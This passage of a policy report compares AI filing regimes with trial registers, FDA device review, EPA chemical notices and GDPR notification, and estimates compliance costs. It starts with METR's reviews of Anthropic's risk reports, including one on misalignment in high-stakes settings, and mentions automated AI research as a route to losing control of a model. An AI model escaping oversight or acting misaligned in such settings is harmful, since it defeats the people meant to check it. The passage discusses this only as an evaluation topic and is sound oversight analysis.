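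The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, with plenty of time left before the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

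More data might not have settled the matter. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed staff and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and training data from inside the company, but did not try the unreleased models itself. According to Brinsa, its main analysis of the scores gave a speed-up of about 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With that much uncertainty, a company can honestly report a speed-up below a threshold of two even if an outsider honestly suspects it is higher.

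Ajeya Cotra of METR was more definite, concluding that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so METR's review may have influenced the decision or only come before it.

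METR's earlier work is a clearer example of outside review changing a document. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic planned revisions, and in May METR (2026) published an updated review and expected similar changes to the public report. The criticism concerned the report's argument, which a company can repair without altering the model.

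The terms of access limited what METR could pass on. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been redacted. Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter review of another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so Anthropic had less to protect. An evaluator with more access can reach better conclusions, but readers may be less able to check them.

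No law appears to have required Anthropic to publish the August report in this form. New York's law was not yet in force, and the European code requires reports to the Commission on models that go on the market. The August report follows the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy, and the commentator Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed a lot of information it did not have to, some of it alarming.

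SB 53 comes closest, because it requires summaries of the risks from internal use. But developers send these to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The summaries also may not have to cover faster AI research, which is not on the statute's list of catastrophic risks, although a company might include it as a step towards losing control of a model. A developer that did cover it could write that the speed-up was below two without giving the figure of 1.97. Officials would then be unable to question that figure, and SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment.

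## What have filing rules done in medicine, chemicals and data protection?

American regulators of medical devices and new chemicals can keep a product off the market until they have the information they want, which California's emergency office cannot do. They also publish how many filings they reject and how many companies withdraw. Researchers have also compared clinical trial results from before and after registration began, but no such comparison exists for AI registers. In 1995 the EU adopted a general duty to report the use of personal data, but the rule failed and the EU later abolished it.

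### Naming the result in advance

Researchers who run a clinical trial measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If they can decide afterwards which of these to present as the main result, even a useless drug has many chances to look good. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. With *k* independent measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is:

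P(at least one false benefit) = 1 − 0.975^*k*

The chance is 22% for 10 measures and 40% for 20. Measures in a real trial overlap, so the true chances are lower, but they still rise with the number of measures.

A trial register is meant to remove this choice. Researchers name a primary outcome in advance, and anyone can later compare the entry with the published paper. A 1997 US law created the best-known register, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000.

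*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials from before and after that year. The trials tested drugs and supplements for heart and artery disease, and were funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency.

| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
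| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to present those benefits as their main results, 12 to 14 of the 25 (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, which is close to the earlier 57%. The range depends on how many of the two actual successes are among the twelve.

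Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. One was that later trials might have compared the drug with a good existing treatment instead of a placebo, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Another was that researchers might have left early failures unpublished, which would make the early record look too good. Kaplan and Irvin found only ten unpublished trials. Even if all ten were early trials that found no benefit, the early success rate would be 17 out of 40, or 43%.

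Their tables suggest that the fall in the share of trials showing a benefit may also reflect a change in what the trials measured. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, had a main outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can usually shift more easily than it can prevent deaths. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share showing a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

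Better medical care is harder to rule out, because ordinary treatment for heart disease kept improving and left less for a new drug to add. The NHLBI also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones. Since every later trial was registered in advance and no earlier one was, the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

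Later studies suggest that large trials often find no benefit anyway. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials. The share without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025. Many leading journals already required registration by 2010, so this rise needs another explanation. Trial size may be one, since the share of trials with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. However, the first period contains only five trials.

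Registration probably explains part of the fall in the heart trials, because the twelve secondary benefits show how much choice researchers would otherwise have had. Nobody has worked out how much of the fall it explains.

### Changing the outcome anyway

Registering a clinical trial does not stop researchers from switching its outcomes. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in a median of 31% of trials.

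Switching may have been more common before registers existed. *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations* describes 122 Danish trials approved in 1994 and 1995, 62% of which had changed, added or dropped a primary outcome. In later samples, the share was 18% to 34%. The improvement is uncertain because the Danish researchers compared papers with the full plans that ethics committees had approved, while later researchers compared them with register entries.

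*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 registered trials on digestive and liver disease. In 32 of these, the researchers had changed when they measured the outcome, which can change the result if a drug helps at three months but not at twelve. They had omitted a registered primary outcome in 21 and made a secondary outcome primary in 13.

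Researchers can also edit the register entry. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined the saved versions of entries for 292 German trials. In 55%, the primary outcome had changed after the trial started, and in 23% the change was major. In 14%, the published paper matched the latest entry only because someone had changed the entry, so a reader who checked only that version would have found no discrepancy.

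Some changes to a trial's primary outcome are legitimate, such as when the trial recruits too few patients to measure the planned outcome, but publications often don't explain them. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found changed primary outcomes in 19 of 87 register entries, and the publications justified only eight of them.

Researchers often report clinical trial results late or not at all. American rules require covered trials to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report results within 12 months of the primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. But only about half of the trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 2019 and 2022 posted results on time, and up to 18% registered late, according to *Retrieval-enhanced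 drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites research showing that 29.5% of trials had disclosed nothing four years after completion. Some research teams had deliberately left a finished trial marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosure.

Journals could catch many of these changes before publication just by comparing the manuscript with the register entry, but evidently they often don't. *Hidden* cites a review of 67 trials that the five leading medical journals published in 2021. The papers reported only 58.2% of the outcomes the researchers had specified, and added an average of 5.3 others without disclosing the additions.

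### Medical devices and the earlier model

Most medical devices with AI reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. A company whose software finds strokes on brain scans could name an older stroke-detection program and show that its own is at least as safe and effective. It would not have to prove from scratch that such software helps patients.

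*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023, of which 668 went through 510(k). Only six of the 691 had a reported randomised trial.

A product can be only loosely similar to its predicate. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found AI products for intensive care whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and kinds of scan.

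A new kind of device without a suitable predicate can go through De Novo, a more demanding procedure. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives outcomes for both routes up to 30 June 2026. It does not separate AI from other devices, but 77% of the AI devices in the 691 were for radiology, so the radiology column is the closest substitute. The table's De Novo figures come from an older year in which every case is closed.

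| | All 510(k), fiscal 2025 | Radiology 510(k), fiscal 2025 | De Novo, fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted for review | 3,867 | 497 | 83 |
| Cleared or granted | 3,234 | 456 | 37 |
| Rejected | 143 | 5 | 18 |
| Withdrawn | 229 | 18 | 17 |
| Deleted, typically for lack of a reply | 157 | 11 | 11 |
| Still pending | 98 | 7 | 0 |
| Average time to a decision | 141 days | 150 days | 270 days |
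| Average review cycles | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.69 |

The FDA had also turned away 7.2% of all 510(k) submissions at a first check, mostly for the time being, before full review began.

The FDA rarely rejects 510(k) devices outright. Only about 1% of the radiology decisions went against the company. But more 510(k) submissions are withdrawn or deleted than rejected, so counting only rejections would miss most of the failures. About 14% of all concluded 510(k) submissions ended without clearance. More than half of the De Novo requests failed.

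The FDA asked for more information on roughly four in five radiology submissions that reached a decision. These tables do not count those requests, but two other figures give a good estimate. A new review cycle begins when the FDA stops its clock and waits for the company to answer, so an average of 1.82 cycles means at most 82% of radiology submissions had a second cycle. In about 80% of all radiology submissions, the company spent eight days or more preparing its answers. The same reasoning gives between 60% and 69% for all 510(k) submissions.

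This resembles the Chinese procedure, in which officials seldom refuse but keep asking questions until they are satisfied. In the American case, though, outsiders can count how many companies give up. They still can't tell what the questions changed, because a company might respond by altering its software, running another test or promising less on the label.

Companies also spent 66 of the 141 days for an average 510(k) decision preparing answers to the FDA's questions. Manufacturers pay fees towards the reviews, and in return the FDA commits to targets for speed. It missed its fiscal 2024 target of 124 days, averaging 139 by its official measure.

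Clearance traditionally covers the device as the company submitted it, and a significant change can require a new submission. This suits a scanner better than a model that its developer wants to retrain on new data. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) therefore explains how a developer can file some later changes in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make the changes it covers without a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need one.

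*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and an assessment of benefits and risks. For example, a plan might let a developer retrain a model to improve its accuracy, provided the new version passes the agreed tests.

The developer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated model had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears). The developer used each patient's data in only one stage of training or testing, and checked that the update was no worse than the original for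 particular groups of patients.

This is much like registering a trial, since the developer commits to a test before seeing the result. But here the FDA has to agree to the test first. Most developers don't yet use the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

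A company that wants to make or import a new chemical in the United States must first send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a pre-manufacture notice, which the agency has 90 days to review. Until 2016, a company could generally go ahead if the EPA did nothing. The agency formally assessed the risk of only about 20% of submissions and dropped the rest from review. Since June 2016, an amendment has required the agency to reach a finding on every notice before the chemical can go on sale. The amendment left the duty to file much the same but turned filing with review into something close to licensing.

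Many chemical filings led to regulatory action or were withdrawn. According to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, companies had filed 40,151 pre-manufacture notices since 1979. The agency had issued 1,729 consent orders, which set conditions on a chemical, and 1,557 separate rules on significant new uses, together equal to about 8% of the notices. Companies withdrew another 5% when the agency was about to act.

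EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports the outcomes of the 2,267 notices completed between the amendment and April 2025, including some for microbes and for new uses of known chemicals.

| Outcome since June 2016 | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Barred, or barred until the company provides more data | 23 | 1% |
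| Withdrawn | 466 | 21% |

A federal court later struck down nine of the 23 bars. The two periods' categories do not match exactly, but the jump in restrictions is far too large to be explained by that difference. The jump suggests that what officials must do with a filing matters more than the duty to send one.

How strictly officials apply the law matters too. Under the same statute, the EPA let 66% of completed notices through without restrictions in fiscal 2019 but only 19% in 2024. A drop that large probably reflects a change in the agency's policy, though the chemicals may also have differed.

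Chemical companies filed an average of 617 pre-manufacture notices a year from 2010 to 2015, but only 167 in 2024. Applications for the low-volume exemption, a lighter procedure for chemicals made in small amounts, fell less, from about 430 a year to 234. As a result, the number of applications for every ten full notices rose from about seven to about 14. Some companies may have kept production small to avoid the full review, and others may have stayed with older chemicals that need no notice.

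The timing makes it hard to blame the amendment alone for the fall in full notices. The steepest drop, from 371 to 178, came in fiscal 2019. That was more than two years after the amendment, and the EPA was unusually lenient that year. Fees, delays and demand for new chemicals could all have contributed.

There is more direct evidence that companies change their filings during review. The EPA says it can sometimes grant an exemption only if the company amends its request to add limits on how it will process, use or dispose of the chemical. In the six months to March 2025, the agency completed 178 first risk assessments and reworked 80, a figure that includes rework to consider new information from companies. But the EPA does not count amended requests, and the changes it describes affect how people handle the chemical, not the chemical itself.

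Review has also become slow. The EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions in June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The American Chemistry Council, an industry group that wants faster approvals, counted 446 new chemicals under review early that year. Of these, 409 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited at least a year. Such delays can keep safe chemicals off the market along with dangerous ones, and keep older, possibly worse chemicals in use.

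### The duty Europe dropped

The EU's data protection directive of 1995 generally required an organisation to notify its national data protection authority before processing personal data by computer. The organisation had to state in the notice who it was, why it wanted the data, what kinds of people and data were involved and who would receive it. The authority put most of this in a public register. Countries could exempt routine processing, and authorities were supposed to examine especially risky processing before it began, but most notices described ordinary business.

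The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, ended this general duty. GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement* explains that the duty caused administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". Lawmakers wanted procedures that focused on high-risk processing instead. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess such processing itself, and consult the authority before starting if it cannot reduce the risk.

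The recital is a political judgement made after two decades of experience, and it gives no figures. The phrase "not in all cases" implies that notification sometimes helped. Still, a notice describing a company's customer database would seldom protect anyone, because an authority that receives thousands of these notices has little reason to read any one of them, and a company can keep its notice accurate while treating the data carelessly.

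The AI Act's database partly follows the same reasoning, because registration covers only sensitive uses and cases where providers claim an exemption. But it resembles the old notification system in that no official has to check the entries.

### Why some filings had more effect

Trial and device filings contain commitments specific enough that a filer can break them. If a researcher registers deaths after one year as the outcome and then reports blood pressure after six months, readers can see that the plan changed. A company that told a data protection authority it used personal data for "customer management" had committed to almost nothing. By this standard, Douyin's random item is one of the few useful details in the Chinese public register.

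Somebody also has to check the filings. The chemical figures are the best evidence, because outcomes changed when the EPA had to judge every notice. Trial registration mostly leaves checking to outsiders, who may spot a switched outcome years after doctors have read the paper.

The penalty also matters, but mainly when officials use it or the filer can't avoid it. The FDA and EPA can keep a product off the market, and a journal can reject a paper on an unregistered trial. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the FDA can enforce the reporting rules for trials the law covers, yet missing results remain common. New York's hiring law similarly sets daily fines but is hardly enforced.

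Four regimes are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially because the stricter ones tend to have all of them. Among the AI rules, China's generative AI filing comes closest to combining them, though it applies them mostly to political content. California's law has a binding commitment and a penalty, but no official check before release.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

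A chemical's structure doesn't change after its notice is filed, and a trial eventually ends, but a chatbot's developer may change the model, its instructions and its filters many times a year. China's latest notice recorded hardly any such changes. Reviews of radiology devices take 150 days on average. If reviewing a frontier model took as long, its developer might have a newer model ready by the end and little interest in releasing the one under review.

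The advance change plan for devices is the most promising template for AI, but general-purpose models don't meet the conditions it relies on. Fibresolve has one job, and doctors can eventually establish which patients had the disease, so its developer and the FDA could agree on what counts as a good update. People use a general-purpose model to write code, answer medical questions and ease loneliness. An update could improve its code but make it worse for lonely people, and no short list of measures would cover everything people use it for.

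Clearance by similarity would work even less well for frontier AI models. The FDA can accept a new stroke detector partly because doctors have experience with the older one. Officials worry about a new frontier model mainly because it may do things no earlier model could, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, so they can learn little about its dangers from an earlier model's record.

Trial registration may be easier to copy, because researchers file a plan for a test rather than a description of a product. Before training a model, an AI developer could file the tests it will run and the results that would delay a release. Safety frameworks already do some of this in vaguer terms, and California lets developers rewrite them if they explain why. A register would at least have to keep every old version. Saved versions of the German trial entries showed changes that were not visible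 in the current ones, whereas New York employers mostly replace each old audit with the new one.

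## What does filing cost, and who bears it?

A filing can cost a company money in four ways. Staff have to prepare the documents, outside auditors or advisers may charge for their help, the product may launch later, and the company may have to change it. The first two are the easiest to price, so most published figures cover them. Delay probably costs more wherever officials review a product before launch. Very few of the figures are measured costs, and most are forecasts or prices from firms that sell help with filing.

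### Registration and compliance in Europe

Registration itself is very cheap. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that a provider needs 2.5 hours to understand the EU database's requirements, sign up and enter a system's details, which costs €100 at €40 an hour. The Commission made this estimate when it proposed to stop requiring registration for systems that providers judge exempt. It calculated that the change would spare at most 1,485 companies and save up to €148,500 a year. That is at most 0.05% of the €297.2 million to €433.2 million it expected to save through its whole package of changes to the AI Act.

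The estimate of 2.5 hours may be too low, since a company might want a lawyer to check an exemption before claiming it publicly. But even if each of the 1,485 companies paid for 16 hours of advice at €200 an hour (both the hours and the rate are invented), the total would be €4.8 million, less than 2% of the package.

Complying with the rest of the Act costs far more than filing. Most of the forecasts in the table come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The last row comes from *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank that helped write the cost study behind the assessment.

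| What a provider of one high-risk system pays for | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Registration | €100 |
| Meeting the data requirements | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Accuracy and robustness, if the company does not already follow good practice | €10,733 |
| Outside review of the documents, for the few systems that need it | €3,000 to €7,500 |
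| A new quality management system, if the company has none | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year |

The costs of data, documentation and user information add up to €10,780. The Commission reduced this to between €6,000 and €7,000, because companies would do about a third of the work anyway. It assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop, so the rules would add about 4%. The customer who deploys the system also pays for staff to oversee it. The Commission put this at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, so over several years the customer could spend more than the provider did.

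The main disagreement is over the quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and corrects its products. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that the Center had probably added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, and that a company pays the full amount only if it starts with no such system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of the impact assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system.

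That is plausible for a maker of medical scanners, but much less so for a ten-person start-up that sells CV-sorting software. The start-up could easily spend more on its first quality system than on developing the product, and its founders would learn very little from an average of €6,000 to €7,000. The Act lets the smallest companies use a simplified system, and the Commission proposed in 2025 to extend this to all small and medium-sized firms.

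Industry forecasts are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association study that puts the yearly operational cost at €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The association represents companies that would have to pay these costs, so it has reason to choose pessimistic assumptions, much as the Commission had reason to choose optimistic ones.

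Nobody can settle this yet, because the duties for these systems start in December 2027. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that companies will have to spend some money before then to audit their existing systems and write the documentation. Until then, the EU's data protection law offers a rough comparison. The Commission's impact assessment cites a survey in which 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on complying in the first year, and 16% more than €50,000. Those figures cover a whole company rather than one product, but they suggest that the AI Act's average cost could be modest even if some small firms face very large bills.

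### Bias audits in New York

The only published prices for New York's bias audits come from the companies that sell them. Langley's *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* puts an independent audit of one tool at about $1,500 to $2,000, and complex work by large firms in the low to middle five figures. Langley's company charges $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three. Another seller, SOMA, charges $9,000 and promises to finish in 21 days. Langley says most firms don't publish their prices, so the typical employer may pay more than these figures suggest.

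Even so, $9,000 a year is trivial for a Fortune 500 company, so fear of lawsuits explains the shortage of published audits better than the price does.

The auditor's fee also excludes the work of getting the data. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law. Because the law binds only employers, auditors had to persuade software vendors to hand over the data. Some were hindered by non-disclosure agreements, and one described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. These disputes lengthened the audits. They are probably worse for small employers, because losing a customer with 50 staff hurts a vendor less than losing one with 50,000.

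The city added work by changing the required calculation from the average score to the median partway through, which one auditor said caused delays. Two interviewees also said that advising companies on responsible AI paid better than the audit. Auditors who advertise low prices may therefore be doing so partly to find customers for more expensive services, though the interviews contain no prices that could confirm this.

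### Waiting and coaching in China

In China, the main burden of filing is probably the wait. Sabio writes in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a full generative AI filing can take several months, with no guaranteed limit, and takes longest when a model needs repeated testing. This is a vendor's estimate, since Sabio works for AppInChina, which sells help with these filings. Apple waited longer, perhaps nearly 13 months, but its service was among the first of a new kind.

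Like NetEase, AppInChina coaches companies through the process, and its guide gives no prices. Sabio says a common cause of delay is a mismatch between the documents and the product, such as when officials find that a safety control the company described is missing or does not work. Coaching that covers only the paperwork is therefore of limited help, and it may lengthen the wait if the agency writes an impressive safety assessment for an unfinished product.

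Filing can also force a company to change its product, and nobody seems to have estimated what this costs. According to Sabio, a foreign company may need a Chinese operating company, Chinese hosting, different content controls and often a different model. Companies that consider filing only after finishing the product may find that their model cannot go through the procedure.

A small Chinese developer that calls a filed model and steers it with written instructions can often use the lighter local registration. If it retrains the model on its own data, which changes the weights, or runs its own copy of an open model, it will probably need the full filing. Suppose a three-person company is building an assistant for pharmacists. Retraining might give better answers, but using written instructions would get the product to market months sooner. The company may well choose the worse product, and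 estimates of compliance spending would not include that loss in quality.

### Subsidies for filing

Chinese cities reimburse part of the cost of filing, and sometimes perhaps more than the full cost. The table shows examples from Pi and colleagues, the Chinese technology news site Laoyaoba, the Hangzhou municipal government, Zhuhai's draft policy of March 2025 and the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology.

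| Place | What the government subsidises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Each registered algorithm | Up to 1 million yuan |
| Haizhu district, Guangzhou | A company's first generative AI filing | Up to 1 million yuan |
| Haizhu district, Guangzhou | A company's first algorithm filing | Up to 200,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou | Model testing and related costs of a generative AI filing | Up to 500,000 yuan, once |
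| Zhuhai (draft) | Computing power for companies with a filing | Up to 60% of the cost, instead of 50% |
| Shenzhen | Customers' purchases of filed models | Normally up to 1 million yuan a year per customer, at most 2 million |

Hangzhou bases its award on what the company spent, so the company should not profit from filing. Haizhu's published rule has no such condition. A company there that spent 400,000 yuan (an invented figure) on its first generative AI filing and received the full million would be 600,000 yuan better off. Haizhu does stop companies from collecting both of its awards in full. Zhuhai's subsidy favours companies that use a lot of computing power. The extra ten percentage points would be worth 100,000 yuan to a company that spends 1 million on computing. A larger company could gain up to about 1.7 million yuan before reaching the draft's yearly limit of 10 million yuan per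 company.

These subsidies move the cost of filing from companies to taxpayers, but they mostly arrive after the filing is complete. A start-up that runs out of money during the review gets nothing. The subsidies therefore do more for companies that could already afford to wait.

### Frontier models and medical devices

Preparing documents is a small expense for the developer of a frontier model. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, forecast that complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build one. The nonprofit deliberately chose high-cost assumptions, including San Francisco salaries, five staff working full-time for three months, and a second outside evaluation after the model fails the first. The final law differs from the draft used for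 this forecast.

California's official cost analyses of bills generally cover state spending, not company spending. A rough calculation for SB 53 can use The Future Society's figure of five people working for three months. If each person costs $400,000 a year (an invented figure), a release costs $500,000 in staff time, and four releases a year cost $2 million. The full duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and $2 million is 0.4% of revenue for the smallest of them. New York's similar RAISE Act should cost about the same. A start-up below the threshold only has to write the short transparency report.

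Delay could easily cost a frontier developer more. If a new model would bring in $1 million a day, a 12-day wait, roughly as long as OpenAI waited with GPT-5.6, would postpone $12 million in sales.

American medical device makers also pay an official fee. In fiscal 2026 the FDA charged $26,067 to review a standard 510(k) submission and $173,782 for a De Novo request. Small businesses paid a quarter of those amounts. The 510(k) fee is a few hundred times the Commission's estimate for registering an AI system in Europe, but it helps pay for officials who examine the submission. The discount deals fairly well with the greater burden of a fixed fee on small companies, but it doesn't shorten the months of waiting.

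### The same filing for ten people and for a large platform

Suppose a ten-person firm with one product spends €1 million a year. A large platform that spends €1 billion a year is launching a similar product, with a team that costs €20 million a year. Each company spends €50,000 on its filing and then waits three months, paying the product's team but earning nothing from the product. These figures are invented.

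| | Ten-person firm | Large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | €1 million | €1 billion |
| Filing | €50,000 (5%) | €50,000 (0.005%) |
| Paying the team for three months | €250,000 (25%) | €5 million (0.5%) |
| Total | €300,000 (30%) | €5.05 million (0.505%) |

The platform pays about 17 times as much as the small firm in euros, but the small firm's cost is about 60 times as large as a share of yearly spending. Most of the small firm's cost comes from the delay. Halving the cost of the documents would lower its total from 30% of yearly spending to 27.5%, while cutting the wait to one month would lower it to about 13%. A government that wants to help small developers should probably prioritize faster reviews over shorter forms.

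The example exaggerates the cost of delay in one way, because a team can do useful work while it waits. But it also leaves out the risk that the small firm will fail. If the firm has €500,000 in the bank and no other income, it can pay its bills for six months, and the wait uses up half of that time. The platform can sell its other products while it waits.

According to figures in the Commission's impact assessment, compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for one system would take 3% to 4% of the €174,000 in value that the average small or medium-sized EU firm adds each year. The share would be 9% to 10% for firms with fewer than ten employees and about 0.01% for large companies.

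According to the Commission, small suppliers suffer more because a large company can spread the cost of learning the rules over more products, spread a product's fixed costs over more customers, and draw on more money to absorb the costs. But the Commission added that most of the costs recur with every new product, so a company with 20 high-risk systems pays them 20 times. A company of any size that builds systems to order may also have to repeat the work for each customer. The Commission's 2025 proposal nevertheless states that smaller companies bear a disproportionate burden.

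### What China's single filers can't show

Of the 3,787 entities on China's algorithm register, 76% had filed only once, which seems to contradict the claim that filing favours large firms. Some of these entities belong to large groups, but a couple of thousand small organisations have probably managed to file. So the cost is not prohibitive for small firms in general, at least for the lighter algorithm filing, which these figures cover. Local subsidies may have paid for many of the entries, though.

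But the register lists only companies that completed a filing. Suppose 1,000 small firms and 50 large ones want to launch a product, and 400 of the small firms and 48 of the large ones file. Small firms would make up 89% of the register, even though 60% of them did not file, compared with 4% of the large firms. The register would look much the same if the 600 small firms that did not file had never existed.

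Researchers could learn more by listing newly founded AI companies and checking a year later which had filed, which had launched without needing to file, and which had closed or changed their plans. They would also need to ask the last group why, since most start-ups that fail do so for ordinary commercial reasons. Without such a study, the case that filing favours large firms depends on arithmetic like the example above, which is convincing about the burden on each firm but can't show how many gave up because of it.

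### When filing helps a small firm

A completed filing might help a start-up reassure a hospital or bank that may hesitate to buy AI from a company it has never heard of. A well-known platform can rely on its reputation instead. The Commission similarly argued in its impact assessment that legal requirements would make customers trust high-risk systems more, and that clear rules would make it easier for suppliers to bring products to market. Small firms outside the high-risk list would also gain from knowing that the rules did not apply to them.

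The direct evidence that filing helps developers sell their products is weak. AI Audits USA, which sells bias audits, tells employers that "a clean audit shortens deals", but gives no figures. Shenzhen's subsidy for customers who buy filed models is more concrete, because a small developer with a filing can offer a product that the city will help pay for. The EU's ban on public authorities using unregistered high-risk systems should have a similar effect. But both advantages come from governments favouring filed products, so they don't show that customers trust those products more.

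How much a buyer trusts a filing should also depend on what the filing involves. A Chinese generative AI filing means that officials have tried the model, though mostly on political content. An EU registration means only that the provider has filled in the form, so a hospital would be mistaken to treat it as a safety check.

There is better evidence that *unclear* rules are expensive. In 2025, the Commission asked companies that had signed its voluntary AI Pact how their costs would change if the high-risk rules took effect before the technical standards were ready. A fifth expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. From these answers, the Commission estimated an average increase of 34%, worth €68 million to €204 million a year, and used this estimate to justify postponing the rules.

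That average is probably too low, because it seems to count companies that gave no answer as expecting no increase. Counting them that way gives exactly 34%, using the middle of each range and 80% for the top group. Leaving them out gives 57%, or €113 million to €340 million a year. These are still companies' guesses about their own future costs, and the companies had an interest in a delay. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates for the wider package overly simplistic and one-sided, and argues that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

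Registering all 7,425 companies that the Commission thought might have to register would cost €742,500 at €100 each. Even the Commission's lower figure of €68 million is more than 90 times that. A small firm without a legal department would probably gain more from a published standard that specifies which tests are enough than from an exemption from registering.

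## Do the records help when something goes wrong?

A filing that changed nothing before launch may still be worth requiring if it helps people find out why a system later did harm. Suppose a council's software wrongly stops a family's benefits in March. An investigator would want to know which version was running that month, who was responsible for it, which risks they already knew about and what they had tested. The investigator would also need a way to find the right entry in the register, such as a number that appears on both the entry and the decision letter.

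None of the main AI registers gives the public all of this.

| Register | Version in use | Who was responsible | Known risks | Tests | Link from an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
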